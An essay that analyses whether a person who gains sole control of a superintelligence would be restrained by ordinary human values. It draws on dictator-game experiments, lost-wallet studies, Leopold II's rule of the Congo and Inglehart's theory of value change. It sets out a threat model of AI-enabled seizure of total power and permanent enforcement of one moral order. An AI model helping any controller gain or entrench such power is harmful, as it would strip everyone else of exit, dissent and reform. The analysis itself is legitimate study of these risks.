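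These answers are a poor guide to what people would impose if they could. Someone who wants the Bible to influence the law may be thinking of the commandment against murder. Majorities in Bangladesh, Indonesia and Malaysia also said that their country could be both a Muslim state and a democracy. The questions about sharia and halakha concerned applying religious law only to people of the respondent's own religion, which sounds more tolerant than imposing it on everyone. But "Muslims" and "Jews" can include people who were born into the religion and no longer believe, and they are most likely to want to be exempt.

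A controller from a rich country who resembles his compatriots is unlikely to be a religious nationalist. He might still want to enforce a secular morality, which the survey didn't cover. Albania's communist government banned religion in 1967 and closed the country's mosques and churches. The Soviet Union prosecuted people who had no recognised job, and in 1964 a court sentenced the poet Joseph Brodsky to five years of exile and labour for "parasitism". France has banned conspicuous religious symbols in state schools since 2004. That law is far milder, and its supporters say it protects children.

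People can hold the binding values without believing in a god. The revised questionnaire measures loyalty with statements about country and community, and authority with statements about leaders, parents and tradition, so a religious nationalist and an atheist nationalist could give identical answers. Individualizing values can also lead a controller to impose rules on others. A controller who cared most about the freedom of the young might forbid parents to raise their children in a strict faith, and one devoted to equality might forbid anyone to earn more than a neighbour.

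### A kind controller with one tradition

Suppose a gentle man who grew up in a close religious community has concluded that people flourish only in communities like it. He has some evidence, because he has seen many lonely and addicted people from the city recover after his neighbours took them in. When he gains control of a superintelligence, he ends hunger and disease. Then he settles everyone in villages, where they marry with their elders' approval, share one faith and look after each other. He allows no beatings. If people have doubts, a patient AI counsellor talks with them until the doubts pass.

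This man has the common core of values, and he applies it to every human being. He gives up his own comfort for others and stays kind even though nobody could punish him for cruelty. If the argument from shared values fails in his case, it fails at the premise of extension, because he has used superintelligence to act on familiar values and produced a world that most people alive today would reject.

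His confidence is ordinary. In *How Tight and Loose Cultures Are Shaped*, a summary of Gelfand's research, Walker reports that people in every country typically think their own way of living makes the most sense, or is the only one that does. This usually does limited damage because nobody can impose a way of living everywhere and forever. A controller of superintelligence could, and three safeguards would disappear.

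People could no longer leave, even if the controller didn't stop them, because there would be nowhere else to go. East Germany's government had to build the Berlin Wall to keep people in, after more than two and a half million had left between 1949 and 1961. Being able to leave helps those who go and also those who stay, because a community that keeps losing its young people has a reason to change.

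There would also be no other society to compare with his. Suppose, for illustration, that any moral order has a 30 percent chance of being badly wrong about how people should live. If ten societies chose their orders independently, the chance that all ten were badly wrong would be 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, and the others could learn from the society that did best. With one order for the whole world, the chance stays at 30 percent. Real societies copy each other's mistakes, so the true difference is smaller, but outsiders have often objected to what insiders accepted, as they did with Mormon polygamy.

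Finally, dissenters could no longer reform the tradition from within. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers, but the Quakers of the Philadelphia region did not forbid their members to own slaves until 1776. A sufficiently persuasive counsellor could have quickly talked the four men out of their doubts and left them at peace.

Losing this safeguard matters more the longer an order lasts. If reformers have a 1 percent chance of ending a harmful rule each year, the rule lasts 100 years on average. If total enforcement cuts that chance to 0.01 percent, the rule lasts 10,000 years on average. The total harm is then 100 times as great, even though the rule is no harsher and affects the same number of people each year.

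### Harms he would see and losses he would welcome

The controller's care would still do a lot of good. If a child went hungry, an elder turned cruel or a village fell into despair, he would recognise the harm and want to stop it. A superintelligence would make him better at this because it could find suffering that no human ruler would hear about. He may well deal with harms of this kind better than any previous ruler.

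The controller would see other losses as successes. A woman who might have been a physicist raises six children and never hears of physics. A gay man marries the wife his family chose and mistakes his unhappiness for a lack of faith. The last person who remembers another religion's prayers dies, and nobody has learned them. More information wouldn't change the controller's mind about the woman or the prayers, because he already knows about these losses and approves. He would notice the gay man's unhappiness, but he might respond by strengthening the man's faith or altering his desires.

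Philosophers disagree about whether the contented villagers have lost anything. The woman with six children may have lost nothing if a good life is simply a happy one, but she has lost a great deal without realizing it if a good life also requires choosing for oneself or knowing the truth. The controller can therefore defend his order with a respectable theory of well-being, and nobody with a different theory would have the power to overrule him.

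Most people would probably still choose his villages over extinction, so the example doesn't refute the weaker claim that shared values rule out fates worse than extinction. It does show how bad an outcome those values can allow, even under a sincerely kind ruler. The outcome also depends on what his tradition prescribes for people who can't adapt. If one person in 50 could never be at peace in the villages, that would be 160 million people today. A tradition of pitying them would produce a very different world from a tradition of punishing them, and a controller with the same capacity for care could inherit either.

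### Whether tradition also binds the ruler

Defenders of authority can reply that tradition limits rulers as well as subjects. In many traditional moralities, a superior owes protection to those below him. The Confucian philosopher Mencius taught that a king who abuses his people loses his claim to be treated as a king, and Islamic jurists have generally held that rulers too are subject to God's law. On this view, a controller who took his tradition seriously would be less free to do harm than one who believed in nothing.

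The questionnaire evidence can't settle whether people who value authority think of it this way. Atari and colleagues first tried out the statement "Authorities should care for those beneath them at all costs" and another saying that rebellion is sometimes justified. Neither is in the final version, where the authority statements concern obedience, respect, elders, tradition and strong leaders. Researchers drop statements for statistical reasons, so this doesn't mean that people reject a ruler's duties. But without such statements, a high authority score shows what someone expects from subjects and almost nothing about what they expect from rulers.

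Historically, such duties seem to have depended heavily on people who could enforce them. In June 1215 King John of England accepted Magna Carta, which restated many customary limits on the crown and allowed 25 barons to seize his castles if he broke it. By the end of August the pope had annulled it at John's request, and the barons went to war. Later kings reissued the charter without the clause about the 25 barons, and their subjects spent generations pressing them to honour the rest.

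A ruler can also change the tradition that is supposed to bind him. In 1394 the founder of China's Ming dynasty had scholars remove more than 80 passages from the *Mencius*, including ones that limited what subjects owe a bad ruler. He couldn't destroy every older copy, and the full text was back in official use within a few decades. A controller whose superintelligence managed every library and school could make such an edit permanent. He might not see it as censorship, because he could sincerely believe that earlier generations had misread the text, and his AI could give him excellent arguments for the reading he preferred.

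Some rulers have restrained themselves. The Indian emperor Ashoka conquered Kalinga in the third century BCE, then declared in an inscription that he felt remorse for the suffering there and now preferred conquest by righteousness. Nobody seems to have forced him to say so. But he kept Kalinga, and in the same inscription he warned the forest peoples that he still had the power to punish them. His example shows that conviction can restrain a powerful man without an enforcer, although he alone decided how far the restraint went.

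The limit that would help the villagers most is a rule against forcing belief, which many religious traditions contain in some form. John Locke defended such a rule in the seventeenth century by arguing that force can make people conform outwardly but not believe, so persecution saves no souls. A controller persuaded by this would have to leave people free to doubt. But the argument depends on a limit of force that superintelligence could remove. If an AI could bring almost anyone to sincere belief through upbringing and patient conversation, a controller who tolerated dissent only because coercion doesn't work would no longer have a reason to tolerate it. To keep tolerating it, he would need to believe that people have a right to live by their own convictions, even mistaken ones, and someone can care deeply about others without believing that.

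## Stated values and conduct when nothing restrains a person

A controller may sincerely believe that people have a right to live by their own convictions, then stop respecting that right once nobody can force him to. The conduct premise is that the common core governs what he does even then. Ordinary behaviour is a poor test of this premise because external constraints are nearly always present.

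Suppose a landlord wants to illegally evict a widow. Her sons might beat him up, his other tenants might hear about it and leave, a court might fine him, and the locksmith might refuse to change the lock. The external constraints on him are retaliation, reputation, law and the need for willing subordinates. A controller of superintelligence could escape all four. His AI could protect him from attack, control what people hear about him, write and enforce the laws, and do the work of soldiers and clerks. No longer needing willing subordinates is probably the biggest change, since every tyrant so far has needed thousands of people to carry out his orders.

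No experiment removes all these constraints, but researchers can weaken one or two at a time and see how much decency remains.

### Giving to someone who cannot refuse

The dictator game is the ultimatum game without the refusal, so a selfish first player, the dictator, would give nothing.

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) reports that usually more than 60 percent of dictators give something, and that the average gift is about 20 percent of the money. A broader pool of experiments puts the average nearer 28 percent. In the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse the offer, students offer between 40 and 45 percent, so the power to refuse seems to account for between a third and a half of what they offer. The comparison is rough because the players were different people, but they still give a good part of that amount when the other player cannot refuse.

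List doubted that the rest was generosity. In the usual dictator game, a person in authority hands a student some money and asks whether she would like to share it, and the most selfish thing she can do is keep it all. List therefore ran a version at the University of Maryland in which some dictators could also take money from the other player. Both players started with $5, and the dictator had another $5 to divide.

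| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| The same, after both players had worked for their money | 47 | 6% | $1.00 taken |

When List gave dictators the added option of taking a dollar from the other player, the share who gave money fell by half. When they could take everything, almost none gave. A student who gives because she wants the other player to have the money should still give when she could also take some, so many givers in the ordinary game were apparently trying to avoid making the worst choice available.

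The last row is more encouraging. When both players had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour, two thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took, and only 13 of the 47 took anything. Later experiments also suggest that people's dislike of taking is stronger than their enjoyment of giving, so a reluctance to take what belongs to others may be more robust than generosity.

That reluctance would protect people who own something the controller would have to take. But if machines did all the work, wages would disappear, and people without property might depend entirely on what he chose to give them, so he could leave them destitute without taking anything from them.

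### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid appearing selfish, even to themselves, by not finding out how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), one player, the dictator, chose between two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the other player $1, while option B paid them $5 each. When dictators could see all the payments, 74 percent chose B.

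Other dictators saw only their own payments. A coin flip had decided whether the other player would get the amounts above or the same amounts swapped between A and B. If they were swapped, A was better for both players. The dictator could click a button to find out for free, but about half didn't. When the players' interests conflicted, only 37 percent of these dictators, including those who clicked, chose B.

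Perhaps some of them didn't click because it took extra effort. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with paper folders, so that learning and not learning took the same effort. They also made sure that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The share choosing B fell from 78 to 22 percent. The experiment had only 54 students, half of whom were recipients.

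The average effect is smaller. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40 percent avoided information they could easily have had, while the majority chose to get it. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

How this applies to a controller depends on why people avoid finding out whether they are harming others. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three possible reasons: people expect others to think less of them, they think the situation makes selfishness more acceptable, or they expect to feel guilty. Someone who worries only about what others think would have little reason to restrain himself if nobody could criticise him. Guilt could restrain him in private, but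 only if he knew he was harming someone. A controller could avoid knowing, for example by telling his AI to get him a palace by the sea without asking who had been living there.

### When people don't know they are in an experiment

Players in these games know that researchers are studying them. In a Las Vegas field experiment described in *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer tested people who did not know they were in a study. An actor approached someone waiting alone at a bus stop, said he was late for a ride to the airport, and offered them $20 in casino chips that he had no time to cash. A second actor stood nearby, talking on the phone. In one version, the first actor added that the person could "split it with that guy however you want".

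None of the 60 people in these two versions gave away any chips. If more than about 5 percent of people would give under these conditions, a result of zero would be unlikely. A third group knew they were in a study and divided the chips between envelopes marked "KEEP" and "GIVE" while the researcher's back was turned, and they did give.

The result is a poor measure of what people do when free of social pressure. A reader at Decision Science News (2013) pointed out that laboratory dictators know the other player has also turned up for the experiment, while the man at the bus stop was just a stranger, and few people would think that standing nearby gave him a claim on their good luck. Commenters in a forum discussion of the bus stop experiment added that sharing meant interrupting someone, which many people hate doing.

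Unobserved people behaved much better in the Dutch city of Tilburg. In *From the Lab to the Field*, Stoop (2012) put a transparent envelope into each of 40 mailboxes, as if misdelivered. It was addressed to a volunteer at the local university and held two €5 notes and a thank-you card. About half of the recipients sent it on. Three other groups of 40, who knew they were in an experiment, behaved much the same, although only a large difference would have shown up in groups this small.

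People in Las Vegas owned the chips they accepted, while the money in Tilburg belonged to someone else. This fits List's finding that people who won't give money away may still refuse to take it from others.

### Lost wallets in 40 countries

The best evidence for the conduct premise is *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), a much larger study of the same reluctance. Research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and police stations in 355 cities. The assistant told an employee that he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left in a hurry. Each transparent wallet held a key, a shopping list and the supposed owner's business cards. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45.

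Employees contacted the owners of 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. Employees in those three countries reported 46 percent of the wallets with no money, 61 percent of those with the smaller sum and 72 percent of those with the larger one.

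Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain this. Security cameras, bystanders and variations in American lost-property laws didn't meaningfully change the effect of the money. The wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98 percent of the cash, so the employees weren't keeping the money and returning the rest.

Cohn and colleagues propose that a person returns a wallet when

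concern for the owner + discomfort at feeling like a thief > value of the money + effort of getting in touch.

A key matters to the owner but is worthless to anyone else, so adding one to a wallet can increase only the finder's concern for the owner. In the three countries where the researchers tested this, the share of wallets reported was 9.2 percentage points higher when they held a key, which is good evidence that people care about strangers. Money makes a wallet more tempting to keep, but people in a survey also said that keeping a wallet with more money would feel more like stealing, and for these sums that feeling apparently grew faster than the temptation.

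Neither the public nor leading economists predicted this result. Members of the public expected the American reporting rate to fall from 73 percent with no money to 55 percent with the largest sum, and leading economists expected a slight fall. People who assume that everyone behaves badly when unwatched may be making the same mistake about a controller.

Critics have mainly objected to the ranking of countries, which ran from 14 to 76 percent. In *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the study in China, which had come last, and checked whether the wallets were still safe as well as whether anyone had emailed the owner. According to NetEase's *中国人诚信度排名垫底?* ("Do Chinese people rank last for honesty?"), only 27.4 percent of owners received an email, but the team recovered 77.8 percent of the wallets because many employees had kept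 them safe until the owner came back.

Yang and colleagues linked this safekeeping to collectivism, a culture's emphasis on the group over the individual. Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn replied that the link came from an error in the statistical analysis and disappeared once they corrected it. The dispute affects the comparison between wallets with and without money less, because the researchers assigned the money at random. But it does mean that a wallet was not necessarily stolen when nobody contacted the owner, so the original figures may understate people's honesty.

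Still, the employees were under considerable constraint. They were at work, a stranger had just seen their faces, and their employer might have asked about the wallet. They also stood to gain less than $100. Even with the largest sum, 28 percent of owners in the three countries heard nothing, though some of the employees surely just forgot. Nobody knows whether discomfort with stealing keeps growing when a person could take a whole continent, and it may not, because rulers seldom think of what they take as stolen.

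### What power does to people

The wallet and envelope tests gave people a brief chance to cheat. A controller would hold power for years, and that power might change him. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Bendahan and colleagues had participants act as leaders and set payments for themselves and their followers. A leader could earn more by choosing payments that left the group as a whole poorer. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders did this more often when they had more followers and when they had more options.

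A second experiment, with 240 people, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effects of power as the game went on. Powerful leaders with high testosterone were the most corrupt. If this holds outside the laboratory, we should be careful about using a controller's record before he gained control as a reason to trust him.

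The experiment can't fully separate a change in character from a change in temptation, because leaders with more power also had more ways to profit. DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to them, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. In part of that research, however, students only wrote about having power, which is very different from having it.

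The Stanford prison experiment is famous but very weak evidence of how people behave when nothing restrains them. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo assigned students to act as guards or prisoners in a mock jail, and he stopped after six days because the guards had become abusive. For decades, textbooks presented this as proof that ordinary people turn cruel when they get power. In 2019, Thibault Le Texier showed from archival records that the experimenters had coached the guards on how to treat the prisoners and pressed at least one of them to be tougher. The guards may have been obeying Zimbardo's team more than enjoying their power. In a later prison study filmed for the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

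"Power posing" has also failed to replicate. A 2010 experiment with 42 people reported that two minutes in expansive postures raised testosterone and made people take more risks. A replication with 200 people found neither effect, though participants said they felt more powerful. Dana Carney, who led the original study, has said she no longer believes in the effect.

Without these studies, the experimental evidence that power corrupts is suggestive but not strong. Participants hold power for an hour in experiments supervised by an ethics committee, so history may be a better guide to how someone who rules for decades would behave.

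### One king and two governments

Leopold II became king of the Belgians in 1865 and also ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium, the constitution required a minister to countersign his acts, and the ministers needed parliament's support. In the Congo, he could rule by decree.

During Leopold II's reign, the Belgian parliament restricted child labour and gave every adult man at least one vote. Troops shot strikers in Belgium in 1886, but nothing there resembled the Congo, where Leopold's agents forced villagers to collect wild rubber. They held women hostage until the men brought in enough, and soldiers burned villages that resisted. Soldiers also cut off hands, often to prove to their officers that they had not wasted cartridges. Nobody took a census, so estimates of deaths range from around a million to 10 million or more. Hunger and disease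 caused many of the deaths, and forced labour made both worse.

Leopold's stated values were good. In 1876 he told a conference of geographers in Brussels that bringing civilization to central Africa was "a crusade worthy of this century of progress". He later hosted an international conference against the slave trade. These declarations helped him win foreign support for his claim to the territory, so he had good reason to make them whether or not he believed them. His decrees also treated any land the villagers weren't visibly occupying as vacant, so taking its rubber and ivory didn't legally count as theft.

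The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita uses the contrast to argue that rulers treat people well when they need broad support to stay in power. Leopold governed both countries in the same years, so his character alone can't explain the difference. He seems to have wanted money, territory and grand buildings, as many rulers have, and he wasn't a fanatic.

But Belgium and the Congo differed in more than the constitution. Most Europeans of the time considered Africans inferior, and Leopold might never have treated Belgians this way even if he had ruled them alone. He never visited the Congo, so he didn't have to watch what his agents did. The market for rubber tyres grew quickly in the 1890s, which made each extra basket of rubber valuable. In the neighbouring French Congo, companies with government concessions also took hostages and forced people to gather rubber, although France was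 a republic with elections and courts.

The French case suggests that a constitution at home protects the people who can use its constraints, but doesn't make a government behave decently everywhere. Congolese villagers could not vote or sue in either Brussels or Paris. So Leopold's record is strong evidence that a ruler can preach care and fairness while allowing atrocities, but we can't determine from it how much of the harm came from unchecked power and how much from racism and distance. All three could be present under a controller of superintelligence, since most of his subjects would be foreigners he never met.

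Foreign opinion was the one constraint Leopold faced in the Congo. Missionaries photographed mutilated villagers, the British consul Roger Casement published a damning report in 1904, and activists in Britain and the United States campaigned against the abuses. Under this pressure, Belgium took the colony from him in 1908. For years, concern for his reputation had not been enough to make him stop the abuses, but before the handover it led him to have most of the colony's archives burned to hide what had happened.

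### Tyrants who still needed people

Even Leopold depended on soldiers, traders and bankers. One commenter on Davidson's essay argues that history understates how badly an unconstrained ruler would behave, because most conquerors had practical reasons to get along with at least some people. Hitler protected his inner circle while he pursued genocide, but he needed its cooperation. The commenter finds it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI he preferred.

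Two events from Hitler's rule strengthen the argument. In August 1941 he officially halted the gassing of disabled people after protests in Germany, including a public sermon by the bishop of Münster, Clemens von Galen. The killing continued more quietly by other methods, but the regime evidently felt it had to consider what Germans would tolerate during a war. In March 1945 he ordered the destruction of Germany's own bridges, factories and power supplies as the Allies advanced. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked to obstruct the order, and many officials didn't carry it out, whereas an AI aligned with Hitler's intent would have obeyed.

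The second case is especially troubling for the argument from shared values because the victims would have been the people Hitler claimed to love. It suggests that a dictator can stop being loyal to his own group when he thinks it has failed him, and that the group's only protection may then be the decency of his subordinates.

Yet dependence on people has also caused a lot of cruelty. Leopold's agents took hostages to force villagers to gather rubber, and a machine that gathered it would have removed that reason. Slaveholders whipped people because they wanted their labour. Stalin had many of his own senior officers shot in 1937 and 1938, probably in part because he feared they could use their troops against him. So history may understate how cruel a controller of superintelligence would be if he wanted others dead, and overstate how cruel he would be if his only reasons for cruelty were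 needing people's work or fearing them.

Another commenter replies that a ruler would still need people for things no machine could provide. Once their physical needs are met, most of what people want concerns other people. Whether they want unconditional love or want everyone to cower before them, they want it from humans, and an imitation probably wouldn't do. On this view, even a thoroughly selfish controller has a reason to keep humanity alive.

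The first commenter doubts that humans would keep this advantage. AIs could be funnier, braver, friendlier and more attractive than any human companion, so an uncaring dictator might come to prefer them. There is little evidence either way so far. Some people already grow attached to chatbots, but most of them have not given up human company. A man who had spent his life competing for other men's respect might also find a machine's respect worthless.

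How a controller treated the people he kept would depend partly on what he wanted from them. If he wanted real affection, he would have to leave them free enough to withhold it, which would give them some protection. But if he enjoyed being feared, his need for human subjects could be worse for them than his indifference would be.

One commenter in the discussion suggests that most of the harm would stay local. Few people have strong preferences about what happens in other galaxies, so a cruel ruler might make life miserable for those around him and neglect everyone else. That is plausible for a ruler who simply enjoys bullying his courtiers. But another commenter answers that most people have beliefs about how societies should work and how others should live, however far away those others are. Past rulers had to leave remote villages mostly to themselves because they had too few officials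 to send, whereas a controller whose AI could staff every village would have to choose to leave them alone.

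## Whether security and abundance make a ruler more tolerant

Leopold wanted money from rubber, and Hitler wanted farmland in the east. A controller of superintelligence might need neither, because machines could supply him with more than he could use. Defenders of the argument from shared values can therefore say that past tyrants, who ruled in a world of scarcity, are a poor guide to how he would behave. They can add that people tend to become more tolerant as their lives become safer. The best-known theory of how values change supports part of this argument.

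### Growing up with survival assured

Ronald Inglehart developed the theory from the 1970s onwards, later with Christian Welzel. It centres on existential security, the sense that one can take survival for granted. *After Postmaterialism* (Inglehart, 2016) restates its two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people put their most pressing needs first. Hungry or frightened people care most about food and safety, while secure people care more about belonging, esteem and free choice. The socialization hypothesis is that people's basic values reflect the conditions they grew up in and change relatively little after that. A society's values therefore change mainly as younger generations replace older ones, which takes decades.

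Inglehart called people who put order and economic stability first Materialists, and those who put free speech and participation first Postmaterialists. In six West European countries, Materialists outnumbered Postmaterialists by four to one in 1970, but by 2006 there were slightly more Postmaterialists. The generations born after the Second World War kept their values into middle age, although critics had argued that young people always prefer freedom and would become Materialists as they aged. Every generation became slightly more or less Postmaterialist as economic conditions changed, but these fluctuations mostly cancelled out.

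The theory now uses two broader dimensions, set out in the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how much religious doctrine matters in a society. The other runs from survival values, which put safety and conformity first, to self-expression values, which put individual freedom first and include tolerance of gay people and foreigners. In *Cultural Evolution* (2018), Inglehart also describes how people rally behind a strong leader, demand conformity and reject outsiders when security declines. He calls this response the Authoritarian Reflex.

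### Rich countries that stayed illiberal

The World Values Survey's optimistic interpretation of its results so far is that as populations become richer, better educated and longer-lived, their descendants become more secular and self-expressive. The survey's latest complete round ended in 2022. The next began in January 2024 and should run through 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*.

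Other research supports this. *Materialist and Postmaterialist Value Trajectories and Its Determining Factors* (2025) compared generations in 24 post-communist countries. In most of them, people born between 1991 and 2000 held stronger postmaterialist values than their elders, especially in the richer countries. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 rules on matters such as public behavior.

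But countries have also moved apart. Kurier's *Problematisch für Migration* describes an analysis of World Values Survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. In the first surveys, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis considered obedience important in children. In the latest, the figures were 18 and 49 percent. Of the 40 values tracked, 27 diverged. The spread between countries grew most on whether homosexuality is justifiable, where it more than doubled. Most of the divergence happened in the earlier rounds, and countries in the same region became more alike.

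Welzel thinks the researchers exaggerated the differences. According to Kurier, he believes cultures are moving at different speeds, not in opposite directions. The continental averages mostly fit his view, since support for self-expression rose in Europe and the Americas and stayed about level in Asia and Africa. But Pakistan's growing emphasis on obedience is an exception, and the averages in Asia and Africa have barely moved in 40 years.

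Greater wealth doesn't seem to have the same effect everywhere. Income per person in both Hong Kong and Canada was about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Qatar and Saudi Arabia became rich without becoming liberal. Inglehart's theory allows for a delay between wealth and liberal values, but most Qatari citizens have grown up with oil or gas money and a generous state. One explanation is that religion became part of how people in the Gulf distinguish themselves from the West.

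Russia is harder to interpret, but Inglehart sees it as a case of declining security, which his theory predicts would hold back tolerance. Russians had lived through a collapse in public services, rising crime and falling male life expectancy. The Economist's *Cuando el autoritarismo avanza para “seguridad” de algunos*, the Spanish version of an editorial, cites Russia as a country that held on to traditional religious values while income per head rose twelvefold in dollars between 1999 and 2013. Inglehart's figures, in constant dollars, show income only about doubling over those years, and in 2015 it was just 10 percent above its 1989 level.

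He makes a similar point about China, where the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward is within living memory. Both replies are reasonable, but the theory can accommodate awkward cases in many ways. *Cultural Evolution* explains the long delays by saying that a society's whole historical heritage shapes its values, and something in almost any country's heritage could explain why it stayed illiberal.

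The values that diverged most concern sex, divorce, obedience and the ending of life. Someone can disapprove of divorce and still feed the hungry, so the divergence doesn't show that societies disagree about care. For the same reason, rising tolerance is weak evidence of rising generosity. Cappelen and colleagues surveyed people in 60 countries and did not find that those in richer countries were more generous towards strangers.

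### What the theory predicts about one ruler

Inglehart's theory suggests that a controller's tolerance would depend more on his childhood than on his present wealth. If he grew up hungry or in a war, abundance would come too late to change his basic values much. Someone raised in a comfortable suburb would already have whatever tolerance security gives people, so a superintelligence would add little. Inglehart also found short-term fluctuations, so an adult might become somewhat more tolerant when life gets easier, but these were small compared with the differences between generations.

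The theory also describes populations. Inglehart reports a correlation of about 0.65 between countries' income per head and their share of Postmaterialists, or roughly 42 percent of the variance between countries. Individuals are much less predictable. Even after half a century of peace and welfare states, close to half of the West Europeans who were clearly either Materialists or Postmaterialists were still Materialists.

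Rich countries became more tolerant partly through pressure to conform, which would affect a controller much less. Inglehart writes that acceptance of gay people first spread slowly, as younger generations replaced older ones. Once tolerance seemed to be the dominant view, people felt pressure to conform to it, and attitudes changed much faster. By 2015, he writes, even elderly judges on the United States Supreme Court wanted to be on the right side of history. A controller would have much less reason to worry about how others saw him, and he could decide what the history books said.

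His subjects might well become more tolerant than he was. If they grew up without fear of hunger or violence, the theory predicts that they would come to want more freedom and a say in how they were governed. Inglehart thinks such wishes helped bring democracy to Eastern Europe around 1990, but only after the threat of Soviet military intervention had gone. People's values had been changing for years before that, while their governments stayed in power. A controller's AI could pose a similar threat to his subjects permanently.

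### Fear on a full stomach

Security in Inglehart's sense is a feeling, and a ruler can have plenty of food and still be afraid. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed III had 19 of his brothers strangled when he took the throne in 1595. He was one of the richest men in the world, but his wealth didn't remove the fear that a brother would take the throne from him. Later sultans usually confined their male relatives to the palace, so the fear did not always lead to murder.

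A controller might have less to fear than Mehmed, but he could still worry about a rival AI, a hidden flaw in his own, or the engineers who knew how it worked. These worries would probably be worst in the first months, when he had won control but hadn't yet secured it. He would also be making decisions then about police, weapons and dissent that might be hard to reverse. So even if security does make rulers gentler, he may not feel secure until after he has made the most important choices.

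Rulers can also create insecurity in others. The Economist says that Bashar al-Assad released jihadists from Syrian prisons at the start of the Arab Spring, betting that fear of them would drive other Syrians to support him. A controller who didn't need his subjects' support might still want it, and keeping them frightened would be one way to get it. The Arabic version of the same editorial says that growing security seems to have brought tolerance in countries from Chile to Japan. This is some evidence that the theory applies beyond the West when people feel safe.

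### Whether rich people are kinder

Research on individual wealth is more directly relevant to a single ruler. In 2012 the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues published seven studies suggesting that people of higher social class behave less ethically. In two of them, observers at road junctions in California found that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers or ignore a pedestrian waiting to cross. In another, participants who had been thinking about people of much lower social rank took more sweets from a jar meant for children.

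Jung and colleagues (2023) repeated both traffic studies with larger samples and found no link between a car's status and its driver's behaviour. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop deliberately misdelivered envelopes to rich and poor households in a Dutch city, and the rich households returned more of them. After allowing for the financial pressures on poor households, the researchers found no difference in how much the two groups cared about the envelope's owner.

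Wu and colleagues (2025) combined more than 400 studies with over two million participants and found that people of higher social class were slightly more helpful and generous. The correlation was below 0.1, so class explained less than 1 percent of the variance. This gives little support to either the claim that money makes people callous or the hope that it makes them kind. The richest participants also still had neighbours, tax inspectors and reputations to consider, so the results are weak evidence about how someone who owned nearly everything would behave.

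### A weight of one thousandth

The strongest case for a floor requires only that the controller be extremely rich and care a tiny amount about other people, even if his character never improves.

Suppose he divides total resources between x for himself and y for everyone else. Suppose also that each doubling of resources is worth the same amount to whoever receives it (logarithmic utility), and that he gives everyone else's welfare a weight of w compared with his own. He then tries to make

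ln x + w × ln y

as large as possible. At the best division, he can't gain by moving one more unit in either direction, so 1 ÷ x = w ÷ y, and therefore y = w × x. If w is 0.001, he spends about 0.1 percent of his resources on other people and keeps 99.9 percent.

If a ruler shared only 0.1 percent of the world's output today, nearly everyone else would die. But if a superintelligence raised output to a million times its present level, 0.1 percent would be a thousand times what the whole world produces now. World output is currently around $14,000 per person each year, so dividing that share equally would give everyone about $14 million a year.

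| Weight on everyone else | Output 1,000 times today's | Output 1 million times today's | Output 1 billion times today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Others get about today's output | 1,000 times today's | 1 million times today's |
| 0.000001 | A thousandth of today's | About today's output | 1,000 times today's |
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The weight of 0.001 is also smaller than it looks, because everyone else shares it, which leaves each person about one eight-trillionth. If the controller instead gave each of eight billion people a weight of 0.001, together they would outweigh him by eight million to one, and he would give almost everything away.

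Most people seem to care more than this. A player in the dictator game who hands over 20 percent of the money behaves as if a single stranger had a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. List's experiments suggest that much of such giving isn't real concern for the other player, but even a hundredth of it would be enough here. The calculation also works for parochial people, if they give outsiders some weight. This argument is much better than the claim that all humans are basically good, because it holds even if the controller is almost entirely selfish.

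How much a ruler would share under abundance depends on how we assume utility grows with wealth. Logarithmic utility implies that people give away a constant share of what they have as they get richer. American charitable giving fits this fairly well, since it has stayed near 2 percent of national output for decades while incomes have grown. But nobody has observed how a person divides a million times today's output, and some goals might not have diminishing returns.

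Suppose the controller wants to build monuments and values each new one as much as the last. He then maximizes x + k × ln y, where x is what he spends on monuments, y is what he gives other people, and k measures his concern for them in units of resources. The best division satisfies 1 = k ÷ y, so y = k. Other people get the same fixed amount however rich he becomes, and if k is less than they need to live on, they starve.

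### Wants that keep growing

Davidson's argument that abundance removes many reasons to harm people assumes less than this calculation. It applies even to a ruler who cares about no one, as long as he feels at some point that he has enough.

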